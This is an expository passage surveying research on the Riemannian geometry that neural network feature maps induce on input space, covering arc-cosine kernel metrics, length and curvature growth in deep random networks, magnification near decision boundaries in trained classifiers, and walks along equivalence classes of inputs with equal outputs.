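In 2009 Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul introduced the arc-cosine kernels, which describe infinitely wide random layers without biases. The activation function is zero for negative z and zᵖ for positive z, so p = 0 is a step from 0 to 1 and p = 1 is the ReLU. The kernels depend on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them:

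K(x, x′) = (1/π) ‖x‖ᵖ ‖x′‖ᵖ Jₚ(θ),

with J₀ = π − θ and J₁ = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. Two years later, Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, derived the geometry and found that it differs in kind from one value of p to the next.

For the ReLU, G is the identity matrix, so an infinitely wide random ReLU layer preserves the length of every path, even though it is highly nonlinear. This is because half of the units are active at any input, and for every active unit with weights w there is an equally probable inactive one with weights −w. Since wwᵀ is the same for both, the active units contribute exactly half of E[wwᵀ], and a factor of 2 in the kernel's definition makes up for the other half. The surface still bends through activation space, so two perpendicular inputs of length 1 are 1.17 apart in a straight line after the map,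 although they are still 1.41 apart along the surface, as they were before it.

The step function gives no Riemannian metric. Turning the input by a small angle θ switches a fraction θ/π of the units on or off, and each switch changes an activation by a fixed amount. The squared distance between the activations is therefore proportional to θ, not to θ² as a Riemannian metric requires. For an input of length 1, a sideways step of 0.01 moves the activations by 0.08, and a step a hundred times smaller moves them by 0.008, only ten times less. The measured length of a path therefore grows without limit as the path is cut into finer pieces.

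For p = 2 the metric is

G = 4‖x‖²I + 8xxᵀ,

so magnification grows with distance from the origin. The surface has intrinsic curvature if the inputs have three or more dimensions.

Cho and Saul also tested the step-function kernel and two variants of it in support vector machines on eight classification problems. The Gaussian kernel, whose magnification is the same everywhere, had the lowest error on five of them. They found no clear connection between a kernel's geometry and its accuracy in these experiments.

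### A metric with rotational symmetry

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues extended the calculation to any smooth activation function and added biases. Let the weights have variance σ² and the biases variance ζ². The sum z at an input x is then normally distributed with variance σ²‖x‖² + ζ², which depends on the input only through its distance from the origin. Define a function Ω of the squared distance by

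exp Ω(‖x‖²) = σ² E[ψ′(z)²].

The induced metric is

G = exp(Ω) [I + 2Ω′xxᵀ],

and in d dimensions its determinant is

det G = exp(dΩ) (1 + 2‖x‖²Ω′).

At every input x, G has eigenvalue exp(Ω)(1 + 2‖x‖²Ω′) in the radial direction and exp(Ω) in every direction perpendicular to it. Rotating the inputs around the origin changes neither eigenvalue, because it has the same effect as rotating the weight vectors, and rotation does not change their normal distribution.

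The error function gives a case that can be worked out by hand. Take ψ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with two-dimensional inputs and σ² = ζ² = 1. Writing r for the distance from the origin, exp(Ω) = 2/(π√(3 + 2r²)), and the magnification factor is

√(det G) = (2/π) · √3/(3 + 2r²).

| Distance from origin | Magnification | Stretch outwards | Stretch sideways | Ricci scalar |
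|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.41 | 0.53 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.23 | 0.44 | −7.6 |

Magnification falls with distance from the origin because z tends to be larger in magnitude there, which puts more units on the flat ends of the S. Steps outwards shrink more than steps sideways, and the intrinsic curvature becomes more negative. For a given input, magnification and curvature depend only on the activation function and the two variances, whatever task the network later learns. With a quadratic activation function, magnification rises with distance instead, and with a ReLU it is constant.

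### Small networks are lopsided

The symmetry is exact only at infinite width. For finite networks with the error function as the activation function, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that det G is a sum of Gaussian bumps. With two-dimensional inputs, each pair of hidden units contributes one bump, centred where z is zero for both units and both are steepest.

One example has three hidden units with weight vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If all biases are 1, the three bumps are centred at distance 2 from the origin. Even without training, the magnification factor is about eight times as large at (2, 0), the centre of one bump, as at (−2, 0), which is equally far from the origin (0.184 versus 0.022).

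Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks with 5, 20 and 250 hidden units on a task with a sine-shaped boundary. Before training, the magnification had peaks with no clear relation to the task. At the larger widths it was approximately rotationally symmetric, because the peaks average out in wider networks. A magnification peak in a small trained network is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the same network lacked the peak before training.

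### A circle passing through many layers

In a deep network, each layer stretches what the previous one has already stretched. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues studied this effect in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) by following a circle of inputs through deep random networks. Their activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve. The weights had variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and the biases had variance σ_b².

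The overall size of the signal settles quickly. The mean squared input to a unit approaches a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the size of the original input. After that, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small step by the same average factor,

χ₁ = σ_w² E[ψ′(z)²], where z has mean zero and variance q*.

Nearby inputs converge from layer to layer if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic regime). Large weights make chaos more likely, and large biases make order more likely because they add the same amount to every input's signal.

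To describe the circle's image in each layer, Poole and colleagues used its length and its extrinsic curvature, one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at a point. (A curve has no intrinsic curvature.) If κ is this curvature multiplied by the square root of the layer's width, the rules for passing from one layer to the next are

length → √χ₁ · length,

κ² → κ²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁²,

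where χ₂ is defined like χ₁ but with the second derivative of ψ. The first term in the curvature rule is ordinary enlargement, which flattens a curve. The second is new bending, which the nonlinearity adds in every layer.

In the chaotic regime the two effects balance. For σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3, the default values in their simulations, q* is about 12.6 and χ₁ about 2.37. The curve becomes 1.54 times as long in each layer and is 48 times as long in the tenth layer as in the first, while κ rises from 0.28 to 1.31 and stays there. The curve turns through the equivalent of about 225 circles, whereas simply enlarging the original circle by a factor of 48 would have kept it at one full turn. The curve has to fold to fit the extra length because the signal's overall size is fixed.

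In the ordered regime, the curve contracts towards a point. Its curvature grows, as it does for any shrinking loop, but its total turning stays limited.

The theory assumes very wide layers, and Poole and colleagues checked it against simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer. The predicted lengths, curvatures and correlations between points on the circle closely matched the simulated ones in their plots. The results depended little on width, although narrower networks fluctuated more. Poole and colleagues also proved that width cannot replace depth here. After a single hidden layer with a bounded activation function like theirs, the length, on the same per-unit scale, grows at most in proportion to the square root of the width, whatever the weights. They proposed random networks as a null model for judging trained ones.

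### From a curve to the whole input space

Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, applied the same method to the metric on the whole input space. They found that each wide random layer multiplies the metric by a single number at each point, so a deep random network enlarges or shrinks small regions without changing their shape.

This conflicts with the unequal stretches in the table above. The derivation treats the slope of a unit's activation function as independent of its weights, which removes the separate term for steps away from the origin. The missing term affects only one direction, which is a tiny fraction of the directions when the input has thousands of dimensions but half of them when it has two. In the worked example, the outward stretch at distance 2 is only about half the sideways stretch.

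Amari, Karakida and Oizumi also point out a paradox in the chaotic regime. According to the theory, the distance between the images of any two different inputs approaches the same fixed value as depth increases. But a layer with N units can contain at most N + 1 points that are all equally far apart, and a continuous map cannot break a curve into separate points. They attribute the contradiction to the assumption of infinite width. In a real network the image of a curve remains continuous, but it becomes so crumpled that it resembles a fractal.

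### Depth does not always stretch

Length grows exponentially only when χ₁ is above 1. ReLU networks usually start with random weights of variance 2/N. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ₁ = 2 × ½ = 1, which is on the border between order and chaos and too low for exponential growth.

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved what happens there at finite width. For n₀ input numbers, n_L output numbers and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected ratio of a curve's length after the network to its length before is approximately

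C √(n_L/n₀) exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/nₗ),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and C is a constant slightly below 1. With five inputs, five outputs and ten hidden layers of 100 units, the ratio is about 0.89. With layers of 20 units it is about 0.70. Length therefore shrinks slightly with depth, and faster in narrow networks. Averages over 500 random networks of each design closely followed the prediction. As the layers widen, the loss from depth disappears, in agreement with Cho and Saul's identity metric.

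Earlier work had claimed that length grows exponentially with depth in ReLU networks too. Hanin and colleagues attribute this claim partly to a factor of 2 missing from a published theorem, an error its authors confirmed, and partly to unrealistically large weights. Multiplying all weights and biases by c multiplies the length by c once per layer, so weights 20 percent too large stretch a curve about sixfold over ten layers. Their result means that depth alone does not imply stretching, but it does not affect the findings of Poole and colleagues for the hyperbolic tangent.

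### When features barely move in training

Training can leave the geometry of the hidden layers almost unchanged. In a very wide network, many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output while barely changing the hidden activations, which is called lazy training. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that the kernel K of the random network still describes the hidden representation after lazy training, so the metric keeps its rotational symmetry.

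Such a network can still classify well, because its decision boundary depends on how the output combines the hidden activations. The function it learns depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which compares how the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the magnification of this kernel also depends only on distance from the origin. Neither kernel therefore selectively magnifies the region around the boundary, unless the boundary is a sphere centered on the origin. High accuracy does not show that magnification has become concentrated near the boundary, but if it has done so in a wide network, the features must have changed.

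Zavatone-Veth and colleagues calculated how much training changes the magnification in a wide but finite network for one solvable case, a single hidden layer with quadratic activations and no biases. They averaged over all weight settings that fit one training example, weighted by their probability. The relative change is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of hidden units. If the example is the point (1, 1) with target output 0, a layer of 100 units has about 6 percent less magnification than the random network along the line through the origin and that point, and 1 percent less at right angles to it.

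## Trained image classifiers: magnification near decision boundaries

Amari and Wu modified a kernel to increase the magnification near a decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues hypothesized that deep neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries through ordinary training on labelled examples, in which gradient-based methods adjust the weights in many small steps to reduce the error.

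To test this, they computed the magnification factor √(det G) for a hidden layer at many inputs and several stages of training, and compared where it peaked with where the predicted class changes. In a wide random network, magnification depends only on distance from the origin, so a band of high magnification along the decision boundary would have to come from training.

### Tasks with two input numbers

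The first test resembles Amari and Wu's. The training set was 400 random points in a square of side 2, divided into two classes by the curve y = 0.6 sin(7x − 1). The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 units with a sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. As the learned boundary bent towards the true one, peaks of magnification developed in the same places. With few units the sine shape was poorly resolved, but wider networks had a clear ridge close to the boundary. At every width, magnification ended up highest near the peaks of the sine curve.

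The formula for the determinant suggests why. For one hidden layer of n units and two input numbers,

det G = (1/n²) Σ M²ⱼₖ ψ′(zⱼ)² ψ′(zₖ)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of units and Mⱼₖ is the area of the parallelogram that their weight vectors span. As with the error function, each pair contributes mainly near the point where z is zero for both units. There the two strips in which the units are steep cross, and the pair contributes more if they cross at a wide angle. Take two units with weight vectors of length 4. Where their strips cross, the magnification is 0.5 if the strips are perpendicular and only 0.087 if they meet at 10 degrees. Strips that follow a straight piece of the boundary are nearly parallel, while those on either side of a bend cross, which probably accounts for the peaks.

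Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units on the sine task. All three layers magnified the area around the boundary, and the contrast between high and low magnification increased from layer to layer.

XOR, another toy task, gave a different result. The network must put (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. With hidden layers of 10 to 500 units, wider networks reached the correct classification sooner, but their magnification was more rotationally symmetric, as expected of lazy training.

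### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used one hidden layer of 2,000 units, which reached over 95 percent accuracy on both training and test images. Nobody can plot magnification over all 784 input dimensions, so they followed the straight line from one image x₁ to another image x₂,

x(t) = (1 − t)x₁ + t x₂,

along which the first digit fades out while the second fades in. On the line from a 7 to a 6, the untrained network's magnification varied without clear structure. After training it bulged in the middle, roughly where the prediction changed, and was low at both ends. They also examined the triangle of blends between three images, a 7, a 6 and a 1. Magnification was large near the centre, where several boundaries meet.

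These plots use a logarithmic scale. The magnification factor here is a product of 784 stretch factors, so stretching every direction by 1 percent more multiplies it by about 2,400. A tall peak can therefore come from a small change in many directions or a large change in a few.

### A deep network on photographs

The largest test used ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as car, dog and frog. They replaced its ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth, so that the feature map had derivatives everywhere. The network classified 92 percent of the test images correctly.

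The network maps 3,072 input numbers to 512 in its last hidden layer, so the metric is degenerate and the volume factor uses the product of only the non-zero eigenvalues. Each image checked had 512 non-zero eigenvalues, the maximum possible, so the volume factors at those images cover the same number of directions.

On lines between photographs of a horse and a frog, a car and a dog, and a car and a frog, magnification again rose near the decision boundary and fell towards the photographs at the ends. In triangles containing blends of three photographs, it was highest where several boundaries met. The boundaries there were much more convoluted than those for digits, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the pattern as less clear.

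They then measured magnification at the output of each of the network's four main blocks, after averaging neighbouring activations to reduce each output to 512 numbers. Magnification was highest near the final decision boundary in every block. The contrast between the boundary and the photographs was weakest in the first block and strongest in the last.

Magnification near decision boundaries is relative. Training shifted the whole range of stretch factors downwards at the photographs in the corners of one triangle, so at least part of the contrast with the boundaries arose because the network contracted the space around real images.

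A ResNet-34 with ordinary ReLUs gave the same qualitative picture, with higher magnification in the linear regions near the boundary.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised methods train a network on images without class labels. One such method, Barlow Twins, makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. It then trains the network to give both versions similar features, while keeping different features uncorrelated. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used Barlow Twins to train a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They then used the labels to fit a linear classifier to the network's features, which reached 70 percent test accuracy. Magnification was highest near this classifier's decision boundaries, even though the network had learned its features without labels.

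SimCLR, another self-supervised method, pulls the features of two versions of a photograph together and pushes those of different photographs apart. With this method, magnification dipped at the boundaries instead. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that their choice of ambient metric, the Euclidean distance between unscaled feature vectors, caused this. It may be the wrong measure because SimCLR scales its feature vectors to length 1, which places them on a sphere. They suggest using the sphere's metric, but did not test this.

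The choice could easily matter, because scaling a vector to length 1 divides every step perpendicular to it by its original length. With 512 features there are 511 perpendicular directions, so a 1 percent difference in the original length changes the volume factor about 160-fold. Until someone repeats the measurement on the sphere, however, SimCLR remains a case in which useful features do not show the pattern.

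### What calculation adds

Theory has little to say about how training produces these patterns. Mathematicians can solve the training of deep linear networks exactly, but a linear map stretches its input space by the same amount everywhere. The one analytic result of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues on learning is the Bayesian average over wide quadratic networks that fit a single training example. Its formula for the relative change in magnification is approximately

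(1/n) (y²/‖x₁‖⁴ − 1) (4ρ⁴/3 + (d + 2)ρ² + 1),

where n is the number of hidden units, x₁ the training input, y its target output, d the number of input dimensions and ρ the cosine of the angle between x₁ and the point of measurement. The sign of the change depends on the target. For the input (1, 1), a target of 0 lowers the magnification, a target of 2 leaves it unchanged, and a target of 4 raises it by about 19 percent along the line through x₁ and the origin in a layer of 100 units. One example has no decision boundary, so the formula shows how data can break the network's symmetry but cannot test the hypothesis.

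A later calculation does include a boundary. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, used inputs that depend on two angles,

x = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂).

In their AND task, the correct answer is 1 only if both angles lie between 0 and π. A network with a linear hidden layer learns a single feature, sin θ₁ + sin θ₂. If its initial weights are small, it stretches changes in θ₁ by a factor proportional to |cos θ₁|. This factor is largest at 0 and π, where the angle passes from one half of the circle to the other, and zero at the centre of each half.

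The hidden layer stretches its four-dimensional input space uniformly, so the concentration must come from the shape of the data. Near θ₁ = 0 the circle runs along the sine axis, which the network keeps, and near θ₁ = π/2 it runs along the cosine axis, which the network discards. An angular step of 0.1 changes the sine by 0.0998 starting from θ₁ = 0, but by only 0.005 starting from θ₁ = π/2. Magnification among realistic inputs can therefore concentrate at a boundary without any nonlinearity in the feature map, but only when steps are measured along the data rather than in all input directions.

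### How far to trust the slices

An even blend of a horse and a frog is not a realistic photograph, so the middle of each line is far from the training data as well as near a boundary. Either property could affect magnification. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) used the norm of the Jacobian to measure how strongly image classifiers' outputs respond to small input changes. They found that this sensitivity varied drastically with distance from the training data.

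As a control, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues examined a triangle of blends between three photographs of frogs. The ResNet-34 classified every blend as a frog, and magnification varied only slightly, so blending images is not enough to produce a ridge. In a similar triangle between three aeroplanes, the network misclassified one region as a ship, and magnification rose near that false boundary. High magnification therefore marks the boundaries a network has learned, whether or not they are correct. The control includes only one triangle of each kind, and most of the other evidence on photographs also comes from plots for a few selected pairs and triples.

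Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also ran a check that did not use straight lines. They took a network trained only on ordinary MNIST and compared its magnification at ordinary images of 0, 7 and 9 with its magnification at ambiguous images of the same digits. The ambiguous images came from the Dirty-MNIST data set and were generated by a variational autoencoder. For each digit, average magnification was higher at the ambiguous images (p < 10⁻⁴), but they call for more rigorous study before drawing a firm conclusion. Generated digits may also differ from scanned handwriting in other ways, such as blur, and the test does not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of ambiguity.

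Another difficulty is that the determinant, on a logarithmic scale, gives directions the network almost ignores as much weight as those to which it is most sensitive. A stretch factor that falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the total as much as one that falls from 10 to 1. With longer training on MNIST, the smallest eigenvalues can become too small for the computer's number format, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues warn that discarding them could hide the peak at the boundary. Part of the result may therefore depend on input changes that barely affect the network.

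Magnification is also hard to compute for larger networks. For ResNet-50, a single exact value needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory, which is more than any graphics processor available to the researchers had.

### An early result on curvature

In the first report of this research, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan (2022) reported that training raises magnification and reduces curvature along decision boundaries. They withdrew the curvature results as unreliable in the 2023 version, after finding that automatic differentiation, the standard software method for computing a network's derivatives, had consistently overestimated the curvature because of numerical errors. This problem did not affect the magnification results.

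The corrected version calculates the Ricci scalar from an explicit formula. On the sine task, the scalar still developed a pattern related to the boundary, but it was harder to interpret than the pattern in magnification. One likely problem is that the formula divides by (det G)². Where the magnification is 0.01, the divisor is 10⁻⁸, which greatly amplifies small errors.

In an earlier paper, *Riemannian curvature of deep neural networks* (2020), Piyush Kaul and Brejesh Lall studied the curvature that pretrained classifiers' outputs induce. According to Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, Kaul and Lall estimated derivatives from differences between nearby inputs, which is inexact, and had to assume that the data lie on a known smooth surface.

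Curvature is easier to interpret when the input surface is known. Brandon and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on the XOR task in the two-angle setting and found the highest curvature near the class centres, where the hidden layer folds each circle flat. This result does not re-establish the 2022 claim, because the folding depends on the circular inputs.

### Why the output has to magnify

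Before any of these studies, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) found magnification at decision boundaries using a classifier's outputs, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They measured changes in the class probabilities with the Fisher information metric F and pulled this metric back to pixel space, which gives G = JᵀFJ. They then followed straight lines between MNIST images, such as a 1 and a 7 that the network classified with high confidence. Under G, the length of a small step rose exactly where the probabilities switched from one class to the other.

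Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that this is in some sense unavoidable for correctly classified points. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score s that rises steadily along a path, and assigns the second class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Probability p | Change in p per unit of score | Fisher length per unit of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

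A given change in p is longer under the Fisher metric at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. But p changes so much more slowly at 0.99 that the same input step is only a fifth as long there as at the decision boundary. Even a linear classifier with no hidden layer shows this peak in length at the boundary. In any network, a path from p = 0.01 to p = 0.99 has a Fisher length of at least 2.74. If the output is nearly constant around the images at the two ends, the length must accumulate somewhere between them.

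A hidden layer has no such constraint. Its activations must differ enough between the two ends of the path for the output to change, but they can change at a constant rate. In the linear classifier, the features are the inputs themselves, so their magnification is 1 everywhere. The wide XOR networks and SimCLR also show that features need not change faster near the boundary. The hidden-layer experiments therefore add a finding about learning, since the features in most of the networks studied do change faster there, even before the conversion to probabilities produces its own peak.

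Brandon and colleagues found that a hidden layer can stretch the input space in places away from the final decision boundary. They trained small nonlinear networks on AND, OR and XOR, with inputs on a plane or on the two-angle surface. They measured stretching by the trace of G, the sum of its eigenvalues, which depends mainly on the most stretched directions. The output metric showed stretching at the final decision boundary, while the hidden layer's metric showed it wherever either input variable crossed its own threshold. In the AND task, this includes places where the final answer does not change, because if the second angle is in the half of its circle that counts as 0, the answer is 0 whatever the first angle is. The hidden layer had divided each variable into two categories, and the later part of the network combined them.

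This supports boundary magnification in small networks, as does the circle example in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, which used a network with three hidden units. It also narrows the hypothesis, because a hidden layer may magnify the boundaries of intermediate categories. If early layers of an image classifier separate categories other than the final classes, they should show weaker contrast at the final boundary. This would fit ResNet-34, where contrast grows with depth.

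### Better generalization or excess sensitivity

Amari and Wu magnified the region near the decision boundary to improve generalization (accuracy on new examples). Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether magnification does this in neural networks, and note that it could instead make a network too sensitive to small changes in input. In the extreme case of adversarial examples, changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer.

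Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm often predicts generalization, with better performance in networks that are less sensitive around the data. Magnification at decision boundaries can still help. The output has to change somewhere between two classes, so if it changes little around the images, it must change sharply elsewhere, and this does less harm far from any image.

Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks with a penalty that pushes units towards the flat parts of their activation functions. Along lines between digit images, these networks stretched the input space very little within a class. The stretching peaked sharply at the transition between classes, where the networks strongly stretched only one direction. Ordinary networks changed more gradually and stretched several directions. With sigmoid units, both kinds classified about 97 percent of unaltered test digits correctly.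 When an attack shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, accuracy fell to 0 percent for the ordinary network but only to 94 percent for the penalized one.

The attack results suggest more robustness than they prove. The attack uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, and in a flat region the gradient is close to zero, so the attack can fail even when a harmful change exists nearby. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks that repeat the search many times. Most of them failed too, but these attacks also relied on gradients.

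The amount of decision boundary near the data may matter as much as the boundary's steepness. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated this amount for image classifiers. In two dimensions, a thin strip of width 2ε around a curve of length L has area about 2εL, so dividing the strip's area by 2ε gives the length. The same principle works in high dimensions. They drew 100,000 random points around the training images and used an adversarial attack to count how many lay within a small distance of the boundary.

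They varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, the volume of boundary around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. A second measurement, taken around boundary points between images of different classes, generally increased with dropout, so the convolutional networks that generalized best did not necessarily have a simpler boundary between classes.

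In fully connected networks, the relationship was less stable. On MNIST, for example, dropout reduced the volume of the boundary between classes under one training algorithm and increased it under another. Boundary volume measures how much boundary there is in input space, while magnification measures how fast the features change there, so a network can have a small boundary and still have features that change quickly near it.

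A classifier's test accuracy is a poor predictor of its decision boundary's geometry. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from images to the boundary and how strongly the boundary bends in pixel space. Both depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy.

There is also evidence that a model can generalize well without local magnification. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues discuss a 2022 method by Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues that learns one linear transformation of the inputs and then applies a fixed kernel. With the kernels they mainly use, magnification is the same everywhere, yet the method generalizes better than fully trained deep networks on some data sets.

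Experiments that change the geometry through training give mixed evidence. Brandon and colleagues trained networks of 100 hidden units on the XOR task while withholding part of the input surface. Networks with small initial weights, which changed their features substantially, classified the withheld part correctly, while networks with large initial weights, which changed their features little (lazy training), did not. But initial weights affect many properties of a network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of magnification. When the team added noise to the input angles during training, the stretching at the boundaries decreased and the output changed more gradually, closely matching the true probability of each class given the noise. The appropriate amount of magnification therefore depends on how certain the class is near the boundary.

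A more direct intervention suggests that ordinary classifiers are more sensitive than they need to be. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) describes a training penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher metric pulled back to input space. This eigenvalue is the squared stretch in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial examples fooled the retrained networks less often, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same.

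## Which changes of input a network registers and which it ignores

The metric that a network's output induces on the input space shows which directions of change affect the output, which the magnification factor does not show. A classifier that sorts 784-pixel images of digits into ten classes outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, so its output can change in at most nine independent ways. Therefore, at every image, at least 775 independent directions in pixel space leave the output unchanged, to first order. These null directions have zero length under the metric.

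### Carrying the output metric backwards

To find the null directions, one chooses a metric on the output and carries it back through the network. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian of layer i and Gᵢ is the metric on that layer's activations, the chain rule gives the metric one layer earlier:

Gᵢ₋₁ = JᵢᵀGᵢJᵢ.

As Benfenati and Marta explain in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), Michael Hauser and Asok Ray used this construction in 2017 to define a distance between inputs. Hauser and Ray assumed that all the spaces in the sequence have the same dimension and that the metric stays non-degenerate. Most classifiers reduce the number of dimensions, which makes the metric degenerate.

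A small linear network shows where null directions come from. Its first layer, which Benfenati and Marta use as an example, turns three inputs into two hidden activations,

u = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and v = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃.

Let a second layer output u − v. A step in the direction (8, 1, −5) changes neither u nor v, so the first layer removes it. A step in the direction (1, 2, 0) raises both u and v by 5, which changes the hidden layer but not the output. The input space therefore has two independent null directions, and the hidden layer has one. Later layers cannot restore a direction that an earlier layer has removed, so the number of independent directions that affect the output is at most the width of the narrowest layer.

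### Sets of inputs with the same output

Alessandro Benfenati and Alessio Marta set out a general theory of such degenerate, or "singular", metrics in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022). They call a path null if every step along it has zero length, and two inputs equivalent if a null path joins them. The output is constant along a null path, so equivalent inputs have the same output. For smooth networks whose weight matrices have full rank, each class of equivalent inputs is a smooth curve or surface. Treating each class as a single point gives another smooth space, in which different points are a positive distance apart.

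Two inputs can have the same output without being equivalent. The map (a, b) ↦ a² gives 1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but every path between them crosses a = 0, where the output is 0, so the distance between them is 2. An equivalence class is much smaller than the set of inputs with the same predicted label, because all its members must have exactly the same probabilities. Two images that the network labels a 3, one with probability 0.998 and the other with probability 0.997, belong to different equivalence classes.

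The classes of inputs that share an output can be curved only if the network loses dimensions after a nonlinearity. Benfenati and Marta give an example with three inputs followed by two sigmoid layers of two units each. Its classes are parallel straight lines, although they state that the classes are curves. The second layer is invertible, so two inputs have the same output exactly when they agree on the first layer's two weighted sums.

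### Walking along a class

Consider a function with two inputs and one output,

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y.

Its Jacobian is the single row (x, 1), so the metric has the rows (x², x) and (x, 1). The eigenvalues are 0, with eigenvector (1, −x), and 1 + x², with eigenvector (x, 1). At the point (1, 1), where the output is 1.5, the null direction is (1, −1). Following the null direction from this point traces the parabola y = 1.5 − x²/2, on which the output is always 1.5.

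Benfenati and Marta turn this idea into an algorithm called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class), which repeats four steps:

1. Compute G at the current input and find its eigenvectors.
2. Choose an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, reversing its sign if it would send the walk back the way it came.
3. Move a distance δ in that direction.
4. If the new input is outside the range of meaningful data, for example because a pixel is brighter than white, stop or move it to the nearest permitted value.

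A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues and so moves from one class to another.

The walk consists of straight steps, so it drifts off a curved class. In the example, a first step of length 0.1 raises the output from 1.5 to 1.5025, and after ten such steps the output is about 1.519. A hundred steps of length 0.01 cover the same distance with an error of about 0.002. Shorter steps reduce the drift but require more computation.

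The method worked well on small networks when the steps were short. Benfenati and Marta trained a network with two inputs to reproduce exp(x² + y² − 2), whose level sets are circles. With steps of 0.000002, the walk closed into a near-perfect circle after 1.5 million iterations, and the output stayed constant to within one part in a million. With steps of 0.05, the path left the circle after a few iterations. A less accurately trained version gave an egg-shaped curve along which its output was again constant, because the walk follows the function the network has learned, including its errors.

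Another network learned to predict the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume, and its classes approximated the physical curves of constant temperature. Benfenati and Marta also combined the two algorithms to explore a classifier whose true boundary was a sine curve. Starting near probability 0.5, they recovered a band around the boundary. But when they searched for all points with a probability above 0.9, the walk missed part of the region because some of the classes there left the rectangle of permitted inputs and came back elsewhere. They found the missing part by letting the walk leave the rectangle, and suggest starting from a different point in the same class could also work.

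### Digits and networks with creases

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) extends the method to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks and to equivalence classes of many dimensions. It gives the dimension of an MNIST equivalence class as 774, which is 784 pixels minus ten outputs. But the ten probabilities add up to 1, so only nine are independent and the correct dimension is 775, as the rule in Benfenati and Marta's second paper implies. A grid that branched in every null direction would have more than 10²³⁰⁰ points after ten rounds, so SiMEC follows one random null direction at a time.

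They tested this on a convolutional network with 98 percent accuracy. After 1,000 steps from an image of a 0, the network still assigned the altered image a 99.78114 percent probability of being a 0, unchanged to seven digits. A walk from a 5 gave a similar result. They then used SiMExp on an image of a 4. After 1,000 steps the image resembled a 9, and the probability of a 4 had fallen from 99.7 to about 30 percent. These demonstrations use single images, so they do not show how often a walk across classes produces a recognizable digit.

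In a ReLU network, the dimension of the classes can differ from region to region, because a ReLU's input has no effect where the ReLU outputs zero. Benfenati and Marta propose stopping the walk when G jumps, so that numerical errors don't carry it across a border between regions. This can cut off part of a set with constant output. For example, if the output is max(0, x) + y, the inputs that give 1 lie on the line y = 1 for negative x and on y = 1 − x for positive x. Together they form one bent line, and a walk that stops at the border would follow only the part on one side.

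### Ranking the directions that matter

Benfenati and Marta measure output changes by the Euclidean distance between lists of probabilities. The Fisher information metric gives the same null directions, because any metric that assigns positive length to every real change in the probabilities gives zero only where the probabilities do not change. But it ranks the remaining directions differently. For class probabilities p_c, the pulled-back Fisher metric is

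G = Σ_c p_c (∇log p_c)(∇log p_c)ᵀ,

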